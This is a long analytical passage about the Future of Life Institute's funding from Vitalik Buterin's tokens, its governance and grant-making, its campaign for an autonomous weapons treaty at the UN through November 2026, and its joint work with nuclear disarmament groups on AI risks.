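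Nate Soares of MIRI later called the Puerto Rico conference a turning point, after which academics began to take the risks of AI seriously. Soares belonged to the movement that benefited, but the grants make his claim plausible, since they gave university researchers a practical reason to work on a subject that had attracted little funding. FLI's influence here was on a research field, and apart from its campaign on autonomous weapons, which also began in 2015, it asked governments for very little.

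### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 FLI held another conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. The organisers had condensed recommendations from existing reports on AI into draft principles and sent them to participants for comment. At the conference, small groups discussed and reworded the drafts, and then the participants voted. FLI kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

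The high threshold made the list hard to dismiss as one faction's view, but it also favoured wording that few people could object to. Under one principle, developers should "actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Another is that "an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided". The last one begins, "Superintelligence should only be developed in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". None of the three defines what would count as a violation or names anyone to check for one. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI both endorsed the principles, and their companies went on to compete to build the most capable models.

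On 30 August 2018 the California legislature adopted a resolution, introduced by Republican Assembly member Kevin Kiley, that endorsed the principles as guiding values for AI development and public policy. As a concurrent resolution, it only expressed the legislature's opinion. It did not go to the governor, and it placed no duty on any company or agency. The *Timeline* therefore overstates its effect by describing it as incorporating ethical considerations into state policymaking.

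The resolution is nevertheless unusually easy to trace to the principles, because it names them and gives their number. Within 20 months of the conference, FLI had reached the stage of influencing the wording of an official text, partly because the text placed no burden on anyone. In 2026, FLI still described itself on its home page as best known for the principles.

### Buterin's tokens

In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency that ran on the Ethereum network, sent a huge quantity of their tokens to Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin without asking him. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's AI Strategy* (2026) describes this as a marketing tactic. The price rose steeply, and Buterin gave tokens away. *Vitalik Warns of 'Authoritarian' Outcomes in AI Lobbying* (2026) names two recipients, FLI and CryptoRelief, a fund for Covid relief in India.

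InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* values FLI's share at $665.8 million. This is the number of tokens multiplied by a market price, but selling that many tokens of a joke currency would normally push the price down long before the sale was complete. Buterin expected FLI to obtain between $10 million and $25 million, but says it obtained roughly $500 million, at least 20 times as much (Malwa, 2026, *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*).

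Reports differ on whether the $500 million was FLI's alone. Malwa's headline refers to a $1 billion fund for AI policy, but according to the article, that was roughly the total Buterin's tokens raised for philanthropy, and FLI received only part of it. The tax returns support a figure of about $500 million for FLI's part. In 2021 FLI reported contributions of $670.5 million and a loss of $123.6 million on the sale of assets. If the whole loss came from the tokens, they brought in about $542 million. FLI's net assets rose from $2.4 million to $537.1 million over the year.

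FLI then lost much of this money. Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* record investment losses of $150.8 million in 2022. After both years' losses, FLI had about $390 million left to spend or give away. Bordelon's (2024) Politico article, *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*, brought the gift to wide attention and called it a "war chest". That description is fair, but the headline gives the gift's nominal value, and the gift was worth much less by the time the article appeared.

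### The Lightcone Foundation

In 2022 FLI made grants of $372.7 million, and it held only $11.6 million at the end of the year. Much of the money went to new organisations that its founders ran. The largest known grant was $162,587,667 to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a grant-making charity in Nevada, according to Kindora's *Future of Life Institute*. Another $25 million established the Future of Life Foundation.

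These two grants account for about half of the 2022 total. Much of the rest may have gone to foreign recipients, though this is only an inference. American tax returns list foreign grants by region without naming the recipients, and FLI had a sister organisation in Geneva whose stated activity was grant-making.

Lightcone's first tax return, which Siviq has put online, shows contributions of $162,587,667 in 2022, all from related organisations. This is exactly the amount of FLI's grant. FLI owned very little before 2021 and received only $21,898 in donations in 2022, so nearly all of Lightcone's founding capital came from Buterin's gift.

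Since 2023 the money has been coming back. The table combines FLI's returns and accounts with the grants that appear in Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*.

| Year | Received from Lightcone | Received from all other donors | FLI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | None | $670.5 million | $16.1 million |
| 2022 | None | $21,898 | $379.0 million |
| 2023 | $4.25 million | $624,714 | $16.3 million |
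| 2024 | $21.05 million | $86,620 | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $36,821 | $46.2 million |

FLI describes these transfers from Lightcone differently on its website and in its tax return. An earlier version of its finances page put 2024 income from individual and new donors at $85,000 and said FLI's endowment had covered the rest. Its tax return for the same year shows $21.1 million in contributions. Both are defensible, since Lightcone works as FLI's endowment but is legally a separate charity. FLI's own balance sheet shows only a few million dollars, so someone who looked at nothing else could miss Lightcone's reserve. Kindora puts Lightcone's assets at $174.4 million, which would cover less than four years of grants to FLI at the 2025 rate if its investments earned nothing.

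### The 2025 accounts

The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements*, signed in June 2026, show revenue of $45.4 million for 2025. A note on related organisations identifies Lightcone as the source of $45,197,838, or 99% of the total. Donations from all other sources would have covered about seven hours of FLI's expenses that year.

Spending came to $46.2 million, more than two and a half times the 2024 figure:

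- $26.7 million in grants to other charities;
- $5.8 million for marketing and communications;
- $5.0 million for payroll;
- $4.4 million in legal and professional fees;
- $4.3 million for everything else, chiefly contracts, awards, travel and events.

Through its grants, FLI funds the wider movement as well as campaigning itself. Its 2024 tax return lists $2.5 million for a group of projects that included Encode, the journalism organisation Tarbell and The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other public figures. It also lists $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945. In 2025 FLI awarded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists $315,975 for articles on how AI developers gain influence in politics, the control of information and the armed forces.

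FLI spends little of its budget on lobbying as the law defines it. It has chosen the legal test that limits lobbying by the amount spent, with a ceiling of $1 million. According to Siviq, it reported spending $89,004 on lobbying in 2021 and $401,201 in 2024. Its 2024 tax return also lists $3.0 million for research, outreach and advocacy on policy.

### Who controls the institute

FLI's board in 2024 was the same five people who had founded it ten years earlier. FLI has no members who could vote the board out, and its tax return listed only two of the five as independent. Tegmark chaired both FLI and Lightcone when Lightcone began, and Aguirre, Chita-Tegmark and Tallinn sat on both boards. Largely the same people therefore request and grant Lightcone's money.

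FLI's legal status also depends on a related organisation, the Future of Life Foundation, which FLI established with $25 million of its own money. American law treats a charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, and private foundations face a heavy tax on any money they spend on lobbying. Most public charities qualify by drawing support from many donors or from fees. FLI relies on one fund and could hardly pass a test of broad public support, but it qualifies as a "supporting organisation" of the Foundation, which is a recognised legal form. It may therefore lobby under the same rules as a charity with thousands of donors.

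FLI has rules against some other conflicts of interest. According to its current *Finances* page, it does not accept donations from governments, large technology companies or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. The page gives Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI as examples. Musk could donate in 2015 because he was then an individual without an AI company of his own.

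FLI's rules still allow some ties to the industry. Tallinn, who has also donated to FLI, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. The earlier version of the finances page listed him as the only exception to the rule that donors do not influence FLI's positions. The current version adds that he takes part as one of five directors, all under the same conflict-of-interest policy.

### Buterin's objection

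In March 2026 Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI. He wrote that he had supported it because of a broad plan for reducing existential risks, but that it had since turned to political and cultural campaigning. He thought this campaigning could lead to authoritarian results.

According to MEXC, Buterin doubts that governments can stop people from using AI to design a pathogen by restricting what AI models may do. Anyone can download an open-source model, remove its restrictions and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it. He expects that governments relying on restrictions will therefore be tempted to ban open-source AI, which would leave control of the technology with states and a few companies. Buterin prefers to strengthen defences, for example with secure hardware and early detection of pandemics, and to publish the designs so that everyone can use them. He calls this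 approach "d/acc", where "d" stands mainly for defensive and "acc" for acceleration.

Aguirre, FLI's executive director, had made the opposite case a year earlier in an essay called *Keep the Future Human*. He argued that governments should prevent companies from building superintelligence, partly by limiting computing power. The two positions rest on different ideas of the main danger. If the main danger is a person using AI to make a weapon, better detection and secure computers could remove much of the risk. They would do less against an AI system that could outwit the people defending against it, so limits on what anyone may build look more necessary if that is the main danger. Buterin's warning about state power still applies to such limits, since someone would have to monitor the world's large computing centres.

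FLI's accounts partly support his description of a change. It spent $1.9 million on marketing and communications in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*, and $5.8 million in 2025. Three of the four recent projects on its home page in 2026 were communications campaigns, with titles such as "Protect What's Human". But the whole budget grew, so marketing's share rose only from about 11% to 13%, and grants grew faster than marketing. Whether FLI as a whole has turned to politics depends on what the grantees do with the $26.7 million. Some past grantees, including Encode, exist to campaign.

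FLI was already engaged in political advocacy when Buterin made his gift in 2021, campaigning for limits on autonomous weapons. A donor at the time could have expected some advocacy, but hardly on the scale that followed, since Buterin himself had expected the gift to be worth a small fraction of what it brought in.

Buterin has no legal means of changing FLI's course. FLI describes his gift as unconditional and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and his public complaint is the best evidence for this.

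### The Nya Dagbladet offer

FLI's sudden wealth also tested its procedures. It spent less than half a million dollars in 2020 and was giving away hundreds of millions two years later. In January 2023 Expo, a Swedish magazine that investigates extremism, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by Nya Dagbladet, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. Tegmark's brother had written for the paper.

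Tegmark answered that FLI learned of the newspaper's positions only when it checked the applicant, some months after the offer, and then withdrew it. FLI paid nothing and condemned Nazi ideology. On this account the checks worked, but FLI had already put its intention in writing, and a quick look at the newspaper should have been enough to prevent the offer. Although the sum was tiny beside FLI's other grants that year, the offer damaged FLI's reputation because opponents could cite it whenever FLI claimed to act for humanity as a whole.

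### One donor and the public

The slogan on FLI's home page is "Fighting for a human future", and the page asks readers to help make sure that AI "benefits all of us". Bordelon instead described about two dozen employees using one cryptocurrency fortune to "fixate governments on the AI apocalypse". The objection is that money can buy a group a place in a debate that it would never have earned through its number of supporters, and that a subject can seem urgent to officials because one rich person happened to care about it.

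Some critics go further and describe a coordinated network. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* discusses a New York Post article on a report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, and calls the article's presentation deceptive. The report puts Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker of the former Facebook executive Dustin Moskovitz, at the centre of a tight circle of donors, and names FLI among the recipients of more than $611 million. The charge is weak for FLI. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, whose $1.9 million to FLI is less than 0.3% of the nominal value of Buterin's gift. FLI does depend on one fortune, but it is Buterin's, and he now opposes much of what FLI does.

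FLI's defence is that a large gift without conditions makes it independent. This has some merit, because a charity that has to raise its budget every year may avoid positions that would upset its donors, and one that takes money from AI companies may hesitate to criticise them. FLI does not need to raise money every year or take it from AI companies, and it has not had the Bulletin's money troubles.

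The same independence also removes a check on FLI. Supporters of a membership organisation can withdraw their subscriptions if they dislike what it does, but Buterin, who gave more than all other donors combined, could only complain. Control of the money passed from him to a board of five founders, who choose their own successors and also largely control the fund that pays for FLI's work. Small donations would not necessarily make FLI's positions wiser, but they would give outsiders some say and would be evidence that people beyond the board want the work to continue. FLI counts more than 1,800 donations since it began, which is few for an organisation that has been in the news for a decade.

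FLI's warnings about AI can be correct, and its positions popular, even if few people donate to it. But its funding should affect how officials treat what it tells them. They have good reason to weigh its arguments and the expertise of the scientists it brings together, but much less reason to treat the size of its campaigns as a measure of public demand, which surveys and elections can show better.

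## The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons

FLI has campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons since 2015, joining an effort that the coalition Stop Killer Robots had begun two years earlier. Most of the governments in the talks now favour binding rules, but in November 2026 they agreed only to two more years of discussion and left open whether the result will be binding.

### The landmine model

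Several of the people who launched Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013 had already won a ban on landmines. Jody Williams, one of the founders, had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Human Rights Watch, which coordinated Stop Killer Robots, had helped to lead that campaign.

The landmine campaign first sought a ban through the CCW, the UN convention on conventional weapons, which decides by consensus. In May 1996 its members tightened the rules on anti-personnel mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 and sign a ban. They negotiated it in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and left when it did not get them. In December 1997,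 122 states signed the treaty.

Campaigners repeated the method with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After states in the CCW failed to agree to negotiate a treaty in November 2006, Norway started separate talks, and 107 states adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008.

The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. Supporters argue that a ban can still restrain countries that haven't joined by making a weapon disreputable. The United States did largely give up using anti-personnel mines, but it supplied them to Ukraine in 2024. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the mine treaty between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia. Even committed members may leave such a treaty when they think they need the weapon.

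Mines were also easier to campaign against. They had maimed civilians for decades, and many officers thought they were of limited use. In 2013 Stop Killer Robots was asking governments to give up a weapon that hardly existed and that their armed forces expected to be valuable. The campaign had one encouraging precedent in a 1995 CCW protocol, which banned lasers designed to blind people before armies were using them widely.

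### The researchers' letter

On 28 July 2015, at an AI conference in Buenos Aires, FLI published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers. More than 1,000 people had signed it, including Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and Stephen Hawking, and several thousand more researchers signed later.

The letter's main argument was about proliferation, whereas Human Rights Watch had mainly argued that machines could not obey the laws of war. According to the letter, autonomous weapons need no rare materials, so once a major power began to develop them, others would follow and the weapons would become cheap and common. They would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, for whom weapons that can pick out victims by description would be ideal. The signers compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who had supported bans on chemical and biological weapons.

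Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" left room for defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles. Article 36, a small British group in the Stop Killer Robots coalition, had introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013.

CCW members had already held their first meeting on the subject in May 2014, before the letter was published, but the letter made it harder to dismiss the campaign as a group of humanitarians who did not understand the technology. In December 2016 the members replaced their informal meetings with a formal Group of Governmental Experts. The letter may have helped, but the coalition and several governments had been asking for that step anyway.

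### Slaughterbots

The expert group first met in Geneva in November 2017. During that meeting Stop Killer Robots held an event for delegates and showed *Slaughterbots*, a film of about eight minutes that Russell had made with FLI.

It opens with a company executive on stage presenting a palm-sized drone. The drone recognises faces and carries a few grams of explosive, enough to pierce a skull. The executive boasts that $25 million buys enough of them to kill half a city. Fictional news reports follow. Unknown attackers kill senators from only one party, and then swarms hunt down students who had shared a political video. At the end Russell appears as himself and says that the film combines technologies that already exist.

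Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film misleading in *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine. He accepted that someone could build such a drone and that terrorists might use a few. But he thought the film's mass killings depended on doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones to kill civilians, that nobody would find a defence, and that terrorists could obtain thousands and coordinate a large attack. He argued that simple barriers such as netting would stop many of the drones.

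Russell, Tegmark, Aguirre and a colleague replied in the same magazine. They wrote that manufacturers were already advertising small armed drones and that governments had failed to keep mass-produced rifles away from terrorists. The four knew of no reliable defence against a large swarm. They mainly argued that because these weapons need no individual operators, one person can launch any number of them, so a large attack no longer requires a large organisation. A treaty, they argued, would prevent the mass production on which such an attack depends.

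The war in Ukraine has since provided some support for each side. Both armies use enormous numbers of small, cheap drones, which fits the film-makers' forecast about production. Ukrainians have also hung nets over roads, a defence Scharre might have suggested. Nobody has yet used a drone swarm to kill thousands of people selected by facial recognition.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now uses the film's title as a name for the weapons. In FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Tegmark states that "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians". News reports from the same day are more cautious. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza are semi-autonomous, and humans remain in control for now. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that drones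 able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflicts but are not widely used. The film's name is memorable, but applying it to weapons that people still control gives military officials an easy reason to distrust the rest of FLI's case.

### How one state can block the CCW

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 member states. It is a framework convention, so its main text contains few rules about particular weapons. Those rules are in five protocols, on subjects such as mines and blinding lasers, and each protocol binds only the states that accept it. Members adopted the most recent, on explosives left behind after a war, in 2003.

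Members meet every year and hold a larger review conference about every five years. These meetings set the expert group's mandate, a written statement of what it will work on and for how long. Decisions require consensus, meaning that no state formally objects, so a single state can block a mandate, a report or a meeting's agenda.

Russia and the United States have reasons to object to a protocol they dislike rather than let it pass and decline to join, because other countries would judge their conduct by the new rules even if they had not accepted them. The consensus rule also helps supporters of a treaty, because the countries that build the weapons must at least tolerate any text adopted under it.

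Progress under this rule was slow. The expert group produced eleven general principles in 2019, and the 2021 review conference failed to agree on treaty negotiations. In 2023 members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which could mean a treaty or voluntary guidelines. The group's Dutch chair turned this into a draft known as the rolling text. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), 42 states declared in September 2025 that the draft was good enough to start negotiations, and more than 70 agreed a year later.

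### Votes and a deadline in New York

Meanwhile Austria and its allies took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has one vote and none has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, and a year later it passed a second by 166 to 3. The United States supported both but voted against one in 2025, under the Trump administration.

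On 29 October 2026 the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, called on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to begin negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, according to Magnus Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against. Løvold writes for a newsletter owned by Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty.

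Support for a ban is weaker than this vote suggests. The resolution called for negotiations on "an instrument" but did not require it to be binding, so a government that wanted only guidelines could vote for it. Assembly resolutions of this kind also create no legal obligations.

In October 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), asked states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. ABC News later described 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, while The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) calls it the deadline for a ban. Governments missed the deadline on either reading, but by more if it was only for launching negotiations. Guterres and Spoljaric repeated their appeal in August 2026, warning that the world was close to letting machines target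 people on their own.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty brought two proposals to the Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027, according to *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. Stop Killer Robots preferred a one-year deadline. According to Løvold, it had urged states to reject any mandate that left the result open, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources".

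FLI also tried to persuade the same governments. In September it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the ICRC, the UN human rights office and The Elders, at which ministers called for negotiations to begin in November. FLI had given The Elders money, so the group's support was not fully independent.

On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda. Løvold reported in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. The United States then proposed five years of discussion on voluntary guidelines.

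Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published its count of supporters, titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 as states "supporting or open to" negotiating such an instrument, which is a weaker claim. Even so, if all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members.

The number made little difference once diplomats began editing the mandate in private. The table follows Løvold's account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

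| Time | What the draft mandate proposed |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to codify existing law |
| Friday night | A protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
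| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said informally that its chief negotiator claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The majority kept making concessions, and the diplomats eventually reached an agreement. The expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide whether to make the text binding only after it has finished. Because that decision requires consensus, Russia or the United States can block it again at that point.

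Reactions depended on what people compared the result with. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called it a "significant step forward", and an AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), was almost as favourable. The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, described the result as a glass half full or half empty.

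The new mandate is a small advance on the 2023 one. The expert group had been working on elements that might go into an instrument, and it must now draft the instrument itself. But the mandate makes no progress on the two questions that matter most to the campaign, whether the rules will be binding and whether they will prohibit anything.

### The case against a ban

Russia, which opposes a treaty, argues that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain, and take precautions. It is already illegal to use a machine that cannot meet these requirements, and opponents of a treaty see no reason to ban machines that armies can use lawfully.

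The United States has also made a humanitarian argument, suggesting in a 2018 paper for the expert group that autonomous functions could make attacks more accurate and so spare civilians, in which case a broad ban would lead to more deaths. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can do that by choosing when and where to release a weapon, without approving each target.

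Armed forces also have practical reasons to want autonomy. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the ship's guns must be able to fire automatically. A remotely piloted drone can become useless if the enemy jams its radio link, but a drone that can finish the attack on its own is still dangerous.

A ban would also be hard to verify, because the same aircraft may be remotely piloted or autonomous depending on its software, which an army can change after inspectors leave. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban would therefore restrain mainly the countries that meant to obey it. They proposed that governments develop common standards gradually, through their own weapons reviews and published policies.

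Stop Killer Robots began by asking for a ban on all fully autonomous weapons. It now wants to prohibit those that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and to regulate the rest, so a ship could keep its missile defences. The International Committee of the Red Cross takes a similar position. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is wrong in itself and that better technology cannot fix it. People who judge weapons by how many civilians they kill will not accept this argument.

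The argument that existing law is enough would be more convincing if its supporters were willing to restate that law in a treaty. Friday's draft would mainly have done that, and Russia still refused to negotiate. The verification problem is harder to dismiss. The mine treaty also relies largely on its members' own reports, but a country gains much less from hiding some mines than from being able to switch thousands of drones to autonomous attack in the first hour of a war.

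### What the campaign achieved

The campaign has clearly helped get autonomous weapons onto the diplomatic agenda. States took up the subject under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) seven months after the coalition's launch, and it has stayed on the CCW's agenda ever since. The coalition shares the credit with France, which chaired the CCW that year and proposed the first talks, and with Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert whose report of spring 2013 called for a moratorium.

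The campaign has had some influence on wording, where its effect is easier to trace. Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", and within two years it appeared in the researchers' letter. The ICRC now uses it too. By 2025 the expert group's draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a compromise between the campaign's term and the American one. But that text was a draft, and the mandate of November 2026 does not require any human control. The campaign has not obtained a binding international decision, so there is nothing to enforce.

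### Moving to the General Assembly

After the conference, Tegmark urged frustrated governments to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". The General Assembly's advantage over the CCW is that a majority can both start negotiations and adopt the result.

The UN General Assembly has previously adopted treaties that were blocked in forums requiring consensus. In 1996 India blocked a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Assembly adopted the text within weeks. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade, and the Assembly approved it days later by 154 votes to 3. In both cases negotiators had already finished a text that most major powers could accept. There is no finished text on autonomous weapons, and the opponents of a treaty include two of the strongest military powers.

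The treaty banning nuclear weapons is a closer comparison. In 2017, 122 states adopted it at a conference that the Assembly had called, and no country with nuclear weapons has joined. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign for that treaty, founded Lex International, which now wants a treaty on autonomous weapons.

Moving the talks out of the CCW would therefore probably help the campaign get a binding treaty, and a stronger one, since members would not have to weaken it for Russia. It would do much less to control the weapons in the near future. Members could refuse to build or export them, and their companies might stop supplying parts, but the largest producers would carry on. Whether those countries eventually changed would depend on the weapons acquiring the kind of stigma that landmines did, and armies that are coming to rely on drones will resist change more strongly than they did with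 landmines.

The Assembly route also has less support than the October vote suggests. Those 163 states asked for talks inside the CCW, and some of the 98 that Stop Killer Robots counted were only open to a binding text. Governments that want the major powers to take part now have a reason to wait until the expert group finishes in 2028. The campaign needs at least one government to lead treaty talks outside the CCW, as Canada did for landmines and Norway for cluster munitions. The seven states that proposed negotiations in October are obvious candidates, but their plan kept the talks in the CCW.

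## Joint campaigns on AI and nuclear weapons

FLI began campaigning against nuclear weapons within a year of its 2015 letter on autonomous weapons. It borrowed speakers and methods from older disarmament groups, which have since begun campaigning on AI, partly with FLI's money. They all demand that people, never AI, decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and the US and Chinese governments now accept this. There is much less agreement on how far AI may shape the advice those people receive.

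### Pensions, petitions and prizes

FLI's first nuclear campaign was for divestment, which aims to make a business disreputable by persuading institutions to sell their shares in it. In April 2016, at a conference FLI organised at MIT, Mayor Denise Simmons of Cambridge, Massachusetts, announced that the city council had voted to divest its $1 billion pension fund from companies that make nuclear weapons. Lucas Perry of FLI had helped bring the idea to the council. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Spring Newsletter* (2016), the conference speakers included former Defense Secretary William Perry, the presidents of the Ploughshares Fund and the Federation of American Scientists, and Susi Snyder of the divestment campaign Don't Bank on the Bomb.

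The title of the Future of Life Institute's *Cambridge Divests $1 Billion from Nukes Following Grassroots Campaign* (2016) overstates the result. The whole pension fund was worth $1 billion, and the council did not manage it, so Tegmark and Lucas Perry still had to ask the pension board to divest. According to the minutes in NuclearBan.US's *Agenda Item #11*, Tegmark reminded the board that the council had voted to encourage it to divest, and the chairman replied that the board had a duty to maximise returns for its members. The US Conference of Mayors praised Cambridge's decision that June, so the vote won the campaign some attention whether or not the board sold any shares.

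FLI then supported the UN talks that produced the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its *Open Letter from Scientists in Support of the UN Nuclear Weapons Negotiations* argued that scientists bore a special responsibility because they had invented the weapons. More than 3,700 scientists from 100 countries signed it, according to Kumar (2017) in *FLI June, 2017 Newsletter*. Some of them, such as Toby Walsh, worked on AI. FLI's staff handed the letter to the president of the conference and showed delegates a five-minute video. The Irish ambassador, David Donoghue, called scientists "vital partners", according to Futurism's *3,000 of the World's Smartest Minds Have Come Together*. But 123 states had already voted in late 2016 to hold the talks, so the letter gave diplomats scientific backing for a decision they had made without it.

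FLI also created the Future of Life Award for people who had reduced a great danger without much recognition. The first, in 2017, went to the family of Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from his submarine during the Cuban missile crisis. In 2018 FLI honoured Stanislav Petrov, who had died the year before. He was on duty in 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles, and he correctly judged the alarm to be false. Each family received $50,000. The awards suited both of FLI's causes, since a machine following its instructions might have escalated either incident. FLI later funded university research on the effects of nuclear war, and in 2023 it released *Artificial Escalation*, a short film in which AI in American and Chinese command systems helps to start a war.

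### FLI's money and the older groups

In September 2024 FLI gave the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for 18 months of work on how AI affects nuclear weapons, biosecurity, cyber security and military autonomy. The federation published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), on lessons from the nuclear age, in March 2026. Two months later the partners ended their project with a gala in Washington, where the federation gave awards to advocates, policymakers and others. In its announcement, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described FLI as "the world's oldest and largest AI think tank", although MIRI is 14 years older.

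FLI's 2025 grant to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists paid for a year-long series on the power of AI developers. The Bulletin disclosed FLI's support in *The AI Power Trip* (2025), the newsletter that announced the series.

The Bulletin has a published policy on editorial independence. Such policies normally stop donors from editing or vetoing articles. FLI stated in its *Bureau of Investigative Journalism* (2026) that it had no editorial control over an AI project by British reporters, to which it gave $487,000. FLI's summary of the Bulletin grant contains no such statement, but there is no sign that FLI dictated the coverage. The same newsletter also carried an article warning that a new American visa fee would hurt AI research in the United States, a concern that a group wanting to slow AI development would be unlikely to promote.

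A donor can still influence a magazine by choosing which subject to fund. The Bulletin was already interested in AI, but the grant's stated purpose was to examine how developers were gaining power, which presupposed that they were. Reporters with a different question, such as whether AI could make nuclear accidents less likely, would have needed other funding.

The groups also share people. Robert Elder, the Bulletin's former chief digital officer, runs the Outrider Foundation, which funds work on nuclear weapons and climate change. Melissa Parke took up the issue as head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which led the campaign for the 2017 treaty. Parke (2023) complained in Project Syndicate that governments' new AI policies barely dealt with AI in nuclear weapons systems.

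### How AI could contribute to a nuclear war

Before a nuclear launch, satellites and radars detect something, officers judge whether it is an attack, commanders prepare options, and a leader chooses one. AI could introduce errors at each step, and an early error would affect all the later steps.

AI could cause problems in nuclear early warning. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that American early-warning systems are already semi-automated and that the United States is modernising them. AI could help process and check their data, but it learns from examples, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle.

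AI also cannot account for information it does not receive. In 1979, American warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had loaded a training tape. Lin (2025) pointed out in a presentation to Pugwash, *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI would not have solved this problem, because the knowledge that it was a test existed only outside the command system.

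Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, expects AI to speed up warfare and leave less time for human judgement. Leaders may then have less time to find a mistake. If one country can plan and strike faster, its rival may fear losing its weapons before it can respond, and so prepare to launch sooner. Short deadlines also make it more tempting to hand work to AI, which can shorten them further.

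*AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026), published in the Bulletin, argued that existing AI could cause a nuclear war by overwhelming leaders with information, worsening the blind spots in their thinking and speeding up escalation. One of these blind spots is "psychic numbing", in which people's concern doesn't keep pace with the number of victims. Paul Slovic is a psychologist who studies how people judge risk, and Herbert Lin works on security policy at Stanford.

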